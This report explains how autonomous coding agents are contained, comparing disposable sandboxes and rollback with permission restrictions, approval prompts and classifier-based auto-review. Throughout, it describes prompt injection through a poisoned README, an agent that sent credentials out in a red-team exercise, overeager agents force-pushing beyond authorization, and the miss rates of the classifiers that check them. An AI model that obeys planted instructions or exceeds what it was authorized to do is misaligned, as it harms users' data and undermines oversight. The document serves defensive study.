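# Disposable environments or restricted agents: two ways to contain autonomous AI agents

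## What are the two approaches, and where do they come from?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands and calling tools. The most familiar kind is the coding agent, such as Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI or GitHub's Copilot coding agent. These agents read and edit a project's files, run the tests and install whatever software the tests need, often with nobody approving each command. An agent with enough access to repair a program can also delete it or send it to a stranger, so the people who run agents try to contain them, which means limiting the harm a bad run can do. One broad approach is to make the agent's surroundings easy to destroy and rebuild, and the other is to restrict what the agent can do and reach.

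### One bug, two machines

Suppose a shop's website charges the wrong tax on some orders, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The code is in a repository, a folder of files together with its history of changes. The agent has to find the faulty function, change it and run the tests. It does this in an *environment*, which is the machine, files and running programs in which its code executes.

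In the first approach, the agent works on a machine that exists only for one job. It has full rights there, so it can install or delete anything without asking. The programmer Michael Stapelberg describes a home-built version in *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix* (2026). He found it tedious to review every command, so he runs Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off, inside a small virtual machine that holds none of his personal files. If malware gets in, he can "just throw away the VM and start over".

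A *virtual machine* (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core program of an operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A *microVM* is a small VM that starts in about a second or less, though a full working setup may take a little longer (Stapelberg's is reachable over the network within a few seconds). A *container* is lighter than a VM. It is a group of programs that have their own view of the files and network but share the host machine's kernel. A flaw in that kernel can let a program escape the container.

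The second run takes place on the developer's own laptop, which also holds email, photographs, other projects and many *credentials* (the keys, tokens and passwords that let anyone who has them act on a service). Here the agent gets narrow rights. OpenAI uses the laptop's operating system to confine Codex to a limited area, typically the current project folder, and adds an approval policy that determines when Codex must stop and ask for permission. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and denies it network access by default. If the tax tests need a package from the internet, the agent waits for the developer's approval.

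Both runs use a *sandbox*, an execution environment with an enforced boundary between it and the host machine. An environment counts as a sandbox whether it lasts for one command or for months.

Suppose an outsider has added a paragraph to the project's README file that tells any agent reading it to send the keys it finds to a web address and then delete the project. This is *prompt injection*, which is text in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The case is realistic, as Anthropic notes that a connector to GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a README with malicious instructions into the model's context.

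In the throwaway machine, recovering from the deletion takes a few minutes, because the developer destroys the machine and starts another with a fresh copy of the code. The agent's search for keys finds nothing personal, but if the network is open, the agent can send out anything the developer did put in the machine. On the laptop, the agent can't send anything out because the network is closed, but it can still delete files, at least in the project folder, where it has write permission.

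Engineers use the term *blast radius* for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the potential damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. Both approaches try to limit that damage.

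### What each approach asks for

*Disposability* means containing an agent by making its environment easy to destroy, rebuild or roll back, so that when the agent breaks things, operators can easily undo the damage. *Restriction* means limiting which actions the agent can take and which resources it can reach, to prevent harmful actions.

The two approaches differ in what someone has to know before the agent starts. To restrict the agent on the laptop, the developer (or the company that built the agent) has to work out correctly which files, addresses and commands it will need to fix the tax bug. To run it in a throwaway machine, the developer needs a clean state to return to and some assurance that any damage stayed inside, but doesn't have to predict what might go wrong.

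Destroying an environment removes the damage inside it, though the environment must then be rebuilt and any unsaved work is lost. It does not undo changes to *external state*, the data or conditions outside the environment that its destruction does not reset, such as a cloud database or a message already sent. If an agent has full rights on a throwaway machine but can also write to the host's disk, the machine is no longer really disposable, because destroying it does not repair the disk. A disposable environment therefore needs at least one restriction, a boundary that limits what the agent can affect outside it.

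A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with an open network can send out sensitive files such as login keys, and an agent with an open file system can easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. GitHub's throwaway environments also have restrictions. Copilot works in what *Customizing the development environment for Copilot coding agent* calls "its own ephemeral development environment", where a firewall limits its internet access by default. GitHub's stated reason for the firewall is that surprising behavior or malicious instructions could leak code to remote locations. Rules on which outside addresses an environment may contact, and with what requests, are called *egress control*.

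Stapelberg's setup is less isolated. He starts from what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication, and removes only the private data. His VM can reach the internet, and it shares the project folder and a folder with the agent's own login and settings with the host. A README containing malicious instructions could still get the agent to wreck the project and leak its login and settings, and deleting the VM would not undo the damage. This is a sensible tradeoff for open-source code, which anyone can download anyway, but a company with secret code would want the firewall too.

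### Restriction: confinement and least privilege

Restriction is the older idea, and one of its founding papers, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), addresses a problem very close to that of containing an agent. Butler Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. He assumed that a computer can keep the service out of files the customer has not opened to it. He worried that the service might pass its owner the data that the customer deliberately gives it to do the job. Preventing this is the *confinement problem*. Lampson added that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike poor work, which shows in the service's wrong answers.

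Anyone who runs a coding agent is in the customer's position, because the agent has to see the code to fix it. The outsider who planted the README has the same role as the service's owner.

Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data. The obvious ones are to write a file where the service's owner will find it, or to send a message to a program the owner controls. Less obviously, the service can hide data in the bill, since its owner gets a copy. It can pass one bit at a time by opening and closing a file in a pattern while a second program keeps checking whether the file is busy. It can also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of path, which nobody intended to carry information, a *covert channel*.

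Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would block every leak, but Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed a looser scheme in which any program that the confined one calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well. The customer must also determine everything the program sends through the remaining channels, and the operating system must enforce this, by slowing the program down if necessary. He granted that enforcement might take a lot of resources, and a customer who could tolerate some leakage might accept a limit on how fast data can leak instead. Egress control for agents is a similar compromise, since an agent that can contact nobody is often of little use.

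Lampson also required a confined program to be *memoryless*, unable to keep information from one call to the next, because otherwise it could collect data and pass it to its owner when the owner later called it. The disposable approach meets this condition crudely, by destroying the environment after each task, provided the agent has nowhere else to store information.

The general principle comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The paper set out eight design principles. The best known is now *least privilege*, which says that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers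 whose names he can supply, but only the boarding agent can print the whole passenger list. Similarly, an agent working on the tax bug needs access to one folder and the tests, but not to the developer's mail.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" says that least privilege mainly limits the damage from "an accident or error." This fits AI agents well, because an agent can delete the wrong folder without any attacker being involved.

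Their rule of *fail-safe defaults* is to begin with no access and list what to allow, which makes mistakes easier to notice. If the developer forgets to allow a site that the agent needs, the work stops and somebody notices within minutes. If the developer instead allows everything except a list of bad sites and leaves one off, the mistake may go unnoticed for a long time.

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that preventing every unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers foresaw every threat. "No one knows how to build a system without flaws," they wrote, and they offered their principles as a way to have fewer and milder ones. They also considered recording break-ins reliably instead of preventing them, but found that computer systems rarely did this because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record.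 A disposable machine avoids part of this problem because it will be destroyed whether or not anyone discovers the break-in. Destroying it doesn't recover data that has already left.

### Disposability: crashes, phoenixes and working copies

Disposability came mostly from efforts to keep large services running. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) observed that nobody can build a system that never crashes. Since software must survive crashes anyway, they asked why it should have a second, gentler way to stop. They reduced the design to two equations, *stop = crash* and *start = recover*. In their casual tests, recovering from a crash was also faster than a clean reboot. It took 75 seconds instead of 104 on Red Hat Linux and 48 instead of 61 on Windows XP, and neither system lost important data.

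Several parts of their design have close counterparts in the sandboxes that agents now use:

- The off switch sits outside the component and runs none of its code. Killing the process or turning off its virtual machine will do, so the switch works however badly the component misbehaves.
- Everything that must last lives in separate, dedicated stores, and the component itself holds only program logic.
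- Each component has a boundary that something outside it enforces.
- Components lease their resources for a limited time and never own them outright.

When recovery is this quick, an operator can restart a component that they only suspect is faulty, since a needless restart may do less harm than leaving a faulty component running. In tests with deliberately injected faults, an early prototype with quick restarts completed 78% more client requests than a version without them.

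Candea and Fox were addressing bugs, though, and their proposal does not handle Byzantine failures, in which a component keeps running but gives wrong or even hostile answers. An agent that obeys a poisoned README fails this way. It does not crash or hang, and it may still produce a good tax fix. Candea and Fox suggested adding other known methods, such as running three copies and taking a vote, to turn such failures into clean stops. Work on self-cleansing servers, which return to a clean state on a schedule whether or not anyone suspects a break-in, applied Candea and Fox's reasoning to intruders.

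Server administrators adopted a similar practice because servers accumulate small, unrecorded changes over the years, a problem known as configuration drift. Martin Fowler's *Phoenix Server* (2012), a name he credits to his colleague Kornelis Sietsma, proposes regularly wiping servers and rebuilding them from their recorded configuration. Tools that re-apply a configuration to a running server repair only what they have been set up to control. A rebuild also removes everything else that has changed, including an intruder's hidden files, without anyone having to find it. Fowler still recommends using both methods, because re-applying a configuration is usually faster and less disruptive. *Immutable Server* takes the idea further by describing a server that operators never modify after it goes live, only replace.

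A crash or a rebuild throws everything away, but a developer who wants the tax fix needs to keep some of the changes. A way to do this came from security research. *Isolated program execution* (Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, 2003) describes Alcatraz, a Linux system that intercepts an untrusted program's file operations and sends every change to a hidden store, the "modification cache". When the program reads a file back, Alcatraz combines the cache with the real files, so the program sees its own changes but no other program does. At the end, the user gets a list of the altered files, inspects them, and either discards or commits the changes. A *commit* is the moment at which a change becomes lasting or visible outside the environment.

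*Alcatraz*, a fuller account from 2009 by Liang, Sun and colleagues, compares the two approaches in almost the same terms as this report. A system can restrict a risky request by refusing it, or redirect the request to a copy of the files. Liang and colleagues treat restriction as the last resort because a program that writes a file expects to read the same contents later, and most large programs fail if they can't. Their example is a free photo-album program that must write to the user's picture folders to make an album. With that access, it could also add an attacker's key to the file that controls who may log in. Under Alcatraz, the program makes both changes to a copy, and the user sees the altered login file before accepting anything. Stony Brook University, where the project began, stressed that users don't need to define safe behavior in advance. They do have to recognize unsafe results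 afterward, and Liang and colleagues admit that this takes some expertise.

They call the scheme *one-way isolation* and credit Liu and colleagues with proposing it earlier, in 2000. The program can read the host's files, but its changes stay isolated until the user commits them. This protects the files from damage but does not keep them secret, so a footnote sets aside Lampson's covert channels. Alcatraz also needs some ordinary restrictions. For instance, it refuses direct access to disks and other devices, and it permits only preconfigured network connections, apart from a few standard services.

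### Layers more often than rivals

Most engineers use disposability and restriction together, as layers, but analyzing them as rival philosophies helps show what each measure contributes. When a team gives Copilot the tax bug, the agent works in a throwaway environment behind a firewall, then opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that waits for a person to review it. Microsoft lists branch protections, the rules on what may enter the main copy of the code, among the controls that stay with the team. The machine is disposable, access to the network and the main copy is restricted, and the pull request serves the same purpose as the commit step in Alcatraz.

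A team can also make the two choices separately. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) recommends sandboxing as a sensible default but leaves open whether the sandbox should be short-lived or lasting, which depends on security, cost and continuity of work. Its examples include Shuru, which boots microVMs that reset on every run, and Sprites, which preserves an environment and lets users restore it to saved states called *checkpoints*.

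Researchers keep the two approaches further apart than engineers do. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories, with five papers on isolation and six on access control. These two categories only roughly match disposability and restriction, because the isolation group includes both systems that mainly confine an agent and systems that roll back its changes. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs and permission models against attackers but almost never compare them with one another on a shared benchmark.

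## How is an environment made cheap to destroy?

An environment can be destroyed with little loss when it doesn't hold the only copy of anything important. Operators therefore build each environment from a stored template and move its results elsewhere before deleting it.

### From clean image to deletion

The template is an *image*, a stored copy of a disk with an operating system and tools already installed. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes the image behind Vibe Code Web, a coding agent that runs on Mistral's servers. The image contains Linux, a shell (the program that runs typed commands), the version-control tool Git, and the common programming languages. Every session gets its own sandbox with a copy of this image, so an agent that wrecks the operating system damages only that session's copy.

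Next, the platform starts the machine and copies in the inputs. For the tax bug, the main input is the shop's repository. In the cloud version of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each session gets a new virtual machine with a fresh copy of the repository. It doesn't include programs or personal settings that exist only on the developer's laptop.

If the project needs software that the image lacks, the developer can write a setup script, which runs with administrator rights before the agent starts. To avoid repeating a long installation every session, Anthropic saves the disk after the script's first run and starts later sessions from the saved copy. It rebuilds the copy after about a week, or sooner if the developer changes the script. The copy holds files but no running programs, so if the script installs and starts a database, later sessions will have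 the database installed but not running.

Another way to start quickly is to boot machines before anyone asks for them. Willison (2026), in *The Design & Implementation of Sprites*, explains how the cloud company Fly.io does this for Sprites, which it calls "disposable computers". All Sprites start from the same standard container, so Fly.io can keep a pool of empty ones ready and hand one over in a second or two, while its ordinary machines can take up to about a minute.

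The agent then has to get its results out of the sandbox. At Mistral, the only lasting output is a pull request or a branch, which is a separate line of changes in the repository. The sandbox keeps its copy of the code between requests in the same session so the developer can ask for corrections, but anything the agent has not sent to GitHub is lost when the session ends. Anthropic uses a proxy that lets the agent push changes only to the branch it is working on.

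Finally, the platform destroys the machine. Deno's *Security* describes sandboxes whose disks the company wipes as soon as nothing refers to them any more. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes an Amazon cloud service that gives each user session its own microVM, ends it afterward and removes the session's data from memory. The main exception is outside storage that someone has deliberately attached. Deno lets developers attach a *volume*, a shared disk that remains after the sandbox is gone. An agent that can write to a volume can leave damage there, which developers can prevent by attaching it as read-only.

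### What separates the agent from the host

Containers, gVisor and Firecracker all keep damage inside the environment, but they differ in which kernel handles system calls from the agent's programs.

An ordinary program can read a disk or use a network only by sending the kernel requests, known as *system calls*. A bug in how the kernel handles a system call can let a program take over the kernel.

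In a container, the host's kernel handles the program's system calls. It can refuse some of them, but it is also what an attacker is trying to break. The documentation of gVisor, an open-source isolation system, describes a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". A strict filter on these calls helps, but someone has to tailor it to the program's needs, which is awkward for a coding agent that may install and run almost anything.

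gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, the Sentry, is a program that reimplements Linux in the programming language Go. When a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a private table and answers without involving the host. Some requests do need the host's help, and for these the Sentry makes a limited set of calls of its own. It never passes the program's original call through. According to gVisor, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The drawback is that programs can't use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service.

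Firecracker gives each sandbox a real Linux kernel inside a microVM, and the processor's virtualization features keep that kernel apart from the host's. To get out, an agent that takes over the inner kernel must also break Firecracker itself, the host program that runs the microVM. AWS, which developed Firecracker, left out graphics, direct access to physical hardware and most older devices. Each simulated device adds host code that an attacker could probe.

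*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, relies on the same argument and lists E2B and Vercel among the companies that run agents' code in Firecracker. Seatbelt, the macOS feature that Claude Code's local sandbox uses, shares the host's kernel but enforces a detailed policy there. *SideKernel* leaves open how Seatbelt compares with a microVM, because the answer depends on the kind of attacker.

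*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured how much of the host kernel each design uses by running the same short data-analysis script 100 times in several products with default settings. Firecracker made 13 kinds of system call to the host, gVisor 41, and the container software 62. Filters limited Firecracker to 55 kinds of call and gVisor to 84, while the container software applied no such filter.

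Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked 14 kernel features linked to known types of attack. A program could reach five of them in gVisor, seven in the Firecracker product, 11 in the container and 12 in a microVM product that uses Cloud Hypervisor instead of Firecracker. The last count was higher partly because that product exposed its virtualization interface to the programs inside. A program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and they decline to turn their measurements into an overall ranking. Still, a product sold as a microVM doesn't necessarily have a smaller attack surface than a container.

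### Going back instead of starting over

Destroying a machine also destroys any unfinished work on it. Rollback is a less drastic form of disposability, in which the operator restores the environment to a checkpoint and the agent continues from there. It also works for machines that nobody plans to delete, such as the long-lived sandboxes that Fly.io argues for in *Code And Let Live*.

Checkpoints are most useful when the system can take them often, and copying a whole disk before each step would take too long. Most fast designs therefore use *copy-on-write*, which leaves the original data in place and copies a piece of it only when a program changes that piece. An *overlay filesystem* does this with layers. The clean image sits at the bottom and is read-only, and an initially empty writable layer sits on top. The first time a program edits a file, the system copies the file into the top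 layer and makes the change there. Throwing away the top layer undoes every change at once. (The modification cache in Alcatraz worked on much the same principle.)

Fly.io divides each Sprite's disk into chunks, stores them in cloud storage, and keeps a separate map of where each chunk is. Willison reports that saving or restoring a Sprite takes about 300 milliseconds.

Checkpoints vary in what they save. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 agent systems and found that some, such as LangGraph, save the agent's conversation and progress but none of the files it works on. Coding agents more often save the project folder. Cline saves it after each file change or terminal command, and Hermes saves it before writing a file or running a command it recognizes as destructive. By default, Hermes keeps only 20 checkpoints per project and skips files larger than 10 MB. Project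 checkpoints generally leave out running programs, installed system software and files elsewhere on the disk.

Claude Code's rewind feature covers even less. Anthropic warns that the feature tracks only the edits Claude makes with its file-editing tools, so it can't restore a file that the agent deleted with a shell command. By contrast, E2B saves a sandbox's whole disk and memory, including running programs.

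### Why running programs must go back too

Suppose the agent changes the tax function and starts a test copy of the shop's website, which loads the new function into memory. The new version is worse, so the agent rolls back the files. This restores the old function on disk, but the website is still running the new one. The next test will run code that is no longer in the folder, and the agent may look for a bug it has already removed.

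Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe this mismatch and the reverse, in which a restored program resumes with files that have changed since the checkpoint. One remedy is to restart everything and repeat every earlier command, which took 14.2 seconds on average in their tests. Copying files took only 4% of that time, and restarting the agent and repeating its actions took nearly all the rest.

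A rollback can also leave the agent's own records inconsistent with the restored files. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that removes malware from a repository, scans the result and records that it is clean. If a rollback then restores the earlier files but keeps that record, the agent may release the infected version as verified. The record is genuine, but it describes the files as they were before the rollback. Wu and colleagues exploited a rollback to get past a malware check in Hermes, and they caused a second payment in LangGraph.

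### DeltaBox: saving only what changed

Dong and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei built DeltaBox, which saves files and running programs together in a few milliseconds. It relies on an agent changing very little at a time. In their coding tasks, a typical step altered about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its files.

DeltaBox takes a checkpoint when the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's next reply:

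1. It makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The duplicate shares memory with the original until one of them changes something, so the system has little to copy.
2. It freezes the top layer of the filesystem and puts a new writable layer above it. Standard overlay filesystems fix their layers when they start, so Dong and colleagues had to modify Linux's overlay software to allow this while programs have files open.
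3. In the background, it writes the changed memory to disk, in case it later has to discard the frozen duplicate to save space.

To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches back to the old set of layers and makes a new working process from the frozen duplicate. The restored process gets no new command until the checkpoint's files are in place.

A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds on average, but it finishes while the agent is waiting for the model, so the agent loses no time. A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if DeltaBox has to fetch the memory from disk. Dong and colleagues compare DeltaBox with several common methods. A *Git worktree* is an extra working folder attached to the same repository, and a *Docker commit* saves a container's changed files as a new image. The figures for E2B, CubeSandbox (another microVM system) and DeltaBox are averages from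 the same set of coding tasks, while the other rows show typical ranges.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Restores running programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | No |
| Directory copy | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | No |
| Docker commit and restart | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | No |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | Yes |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes |

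DeltaBox is for work that rolls back so often that even a one-second delay adds up, such as training runs that need many copies of the same starting point, or agents that try one fix, back up and try another. In 12 recorded searches by agents of this kind, saving and restoring added 1–2% to the running time with DeltaBox, 64–86% with E2B and 74–104% with CubeSandbox.

DeltaBox is fast partly because it restores less than E2B and CubeSandbox, which restore a whole virtual machine. It runs many attempts inside one virtual machine, where they share a kernel, and it does not checkpoint files outside the task's repository. This is reasonable for comparing tax fixes, but it protects less well against an agent that damages the rest of the machine.

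### A snapshot around every command

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either all take effect or all disappear. The system runs an agent's harmless commands, such as listing files, immediately and blocks those on a list of destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk. Before running any other command, such as one that installs a package, it copies the project folder. If the command reports an error, the system restores the copy. If the command reports success, the system keeps the changes and deletes the copy.

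This deals well with a common problem, installations that fail halfway and leave a broken mixture of old and new files. In Yan's tests, the system rolled back all 20 commands that failed and blocked all 20 that were on the list. It added about 1.8 seconds to each transaction, mostly from copying a 250 MB folder. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but his own times for a package installation, 4.69 seconds without the system and 6.51 with it, give an overhead of about 39%.

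The 100% result comes from only 20 attempts, and a system with a true failure rate of 14% would still succeed in all 20 about one time in 20. The tests covered ten scenarios in one small Python project, on a test bed that Yan built. The agent ran on a model with about 26 million parameters, tiny by the standards of 2026, so the tests show little about how the system would cope with an agent that can write its own scripts and get around a list of forbidden commands.

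A bigger weakness is that Yan's system rolls back only when a command fails, and many harmful commands succeed. If an agent deletes the wrong folder without an error, the system treats the command as successful and discards the only remaining copy of the folder. It depends on the block list, which is a form of restriction, to catch such commands in advance.

### An agent deletes a system directory

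The agent working on the tax bug might have its own microVM on a platform that, like E2B, can checkpoint the whole machine, including its memory.

- **10:00** The machine starts from a clean image with a copy of the repository.
- **10:05** The agent installs some packages and starts a test database with sample orders.
- **10:15** It fixes the tax calculation and pushes the fix to its branch on GitHub.
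- **10:20** The platform takes a checkpoint.
- **10:35** The agent finishes a further fix, for refunds, and writes three new tests. It has not pushed them.
- **10:40** It runs a cleanup script with a mistake in the path and deletes `/usr/lib`, the directory where Linux keeps code that most programs share.

Almost every new command now fails, including Git, so the agent can neither repair the machine nor push its latest work. Someone, or some program, outside the machine has to step in. There are two obvious ways to recover:

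| | Restore the 10:20 checkpoint | Start again from the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| `/usr/lib` | Restored | Restored |
| Installed packages | Restored | The agent must reinstall them |
| Test database | Running, with its 10:20 contents | The agent must start and refill it |
| First fix, on GitHub | Safe | Safe |
| Refund fix and new tests | Lost | Lost |

Restoring the checkpoint saves the agent from repeating its setup but loses 20 minutes of work, which the operator may be able to recover. E2B restores a checkpoint by creating a new sandbox from it, so the damaged sandbox can be kept for a while, with the refund fix still on its disk. If the operator can read that disk, they can copy the fix out before deleting the sandbox. They should also check where the agent keeps its conversation. If it is stored outside the sandbox, it still includes the three tests, and the operator needs to tell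 the agent that they are gone.

Most of the narrower checkpoints would not help here. Cline and Hermes save the project folder, which doesn't include `/usr/lib`. The same is true of DeltaBox, so its operator would have to replace the virtual machine. Yan's system might not detect a problem, because the cleanup script could finish without an error.

More frequent checkpoints would reduce the loss. One at 10:39 would have saved the refund fix and the tests. But a checkpoint preserves everything on the machine, including any malware. If a poisoned README had led the agent to install a malicious program at 10:10, restoring the 10:20 checkpoint would bring that program back, already running, and the operator would need the clean image to remove it.

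## How is an agent limited in what it can do?

Restricting an agent means checking its actions before they take effect. The checker can be a person, the operating system, a second AI model, or a program that compares each request with a list of rules. These checks cover different things, so the same command can pass one and fail another.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix the tax bug and "clean up the pull request". The agent combines its messy series of changes into one, then tries to run `git push --force`. This command, a *force push*, replaces the branch on GitHub with the agent's version. If a colleague has added work to the branch in the meantime, the force push removes that work from the branch.

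### Asking a person

According to Anthropic, Claude Code could read files freely when it launched but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. If the agent requests a force push, the program pauses, shows the developer the command, and runs it only if the developer approves. The developer may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a colleague is working on the same branch. Approval is therefore a good check as long as the developer reads the prompt.

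Developers see many approval prompts, though. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of them, and within weeks the company saw *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better test is whether they notice a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects, but the drop over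 a session is consistent with fatigue.

Some people turn off approval prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python`. That permits nearly everything, because a Python script can delete files or run a force push. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same rule among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

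Judging a command also takes expertise. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general knowledge work. Anthropic decided that the office workers who use it should not have to read shell commands, so it runs the agent's code in a virtual machine whose limits don't depend on anyone's approval.

A prompt also can't stop anything that runs before it appears. Anthropic received reports of three such flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, Claude Code ran a command from a repository's settings file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read such files only after the developer agrees.

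### Operating-system rules on files and network

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a coding agent's commands run with the same permissions as the user, so the agent can do whatever the user can do. An operating-system sandbox takes some of those permissions away from the agent's commands. Claude Code does this with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

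In the sandbox, the force push starts without a prompt. Git tries to connect to GitHub, but the operating system refuses the connection. Git reports an error, and the branch on GitHub doesn't change. The sandbox blocks the push because it uses the network, so it would also have blocked an ordinary, harmless one.

Because the sandbox limits what a command can damage, most commands no longer need approval. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The AI code editor Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, since an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt and the products asked for approval at different points before sandboxing. Cursor's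 *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a sandbox over very detailed lists of allowed commands.

The rules are usually short. By default, the code editor Zed forbids its agent to write outside the project, use the network, or write to `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a project's history and settings. Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Even simple rules can fail if a folder contains a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. The software must follow the link before checking whether the agent may open the target. Otherwise, a link inside an approved folder can give the agent access to files outside it.

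These rules work regardless of why the agent is acting. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking whether the user had asked for the action would not have helped, because the user had typed the request. A file rule could have hidden the credentials, and a network rule could have stopped the upload, although data can still leave through an address that the rules allow.

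The drawback is that real work often has to reach outside the sandbox. The developer, for example, eventually wants the tax fix to reach GitHub. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Claude Code and Codex therefore let users approve particular commands to run outside the sandbox, but a tired user can approve one they should have rejected.

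### Automatic approval by a classifier

A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case commands to allow and commands to block. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex uses one. The agent works in the same sandbox with the same limits, but when it asks to cross the boundary, a separate reviewing agent answers instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer is separate because developers train the main agent to finish tasks, so it may treat a boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a command should run.

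As an illustration, take 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so it had to stop and ask a person three times, where the older system would have asked 720 times.

Claude Code's version, called auto mode, checks the force push in three stages:

1. It looks for the command on a list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and among the user's own rules. It ignores rules as broad as "allow all Python". A force push is on neither list.
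2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review those through Git. A push is not a file edit.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the command, a slower second pass reasons about the same information before deciding.

The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a command. It also doesn't receive the files or web pages the agent has read, so instructions planted in a README can't reach it directly. Its default rules block force pushes that overwrite history unless the user has clearly authorized them. "Clean up the pull request" doesn't mention overwriting anything, so the classifier should block the command and return the reason to the agent. After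 three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases of "overeager" behavior, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The classifier missed 17% of them (about nine), but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. In one example, the user says "clean up the PR" and the agent force-pushes, so the command in the tax example is of a kind that the classifier can miss.

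Anthropic considers 17% a big improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backward for people who read every command carefully. The later study with paid testers suggests that careful readers are rare. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

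The classifier does much worse when the limits of a task are unclear. An independent stress test, summarized in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones. It missed so many partly because many actions never reached the classifier, but even among those that belonged to the third stage, it missed 70.3%. The test was designed to be hard, so the results don't predict the miss rate in ordinary work. They are consistent with Anthropic's finding that the classifier has more trouble judging consent than danger.

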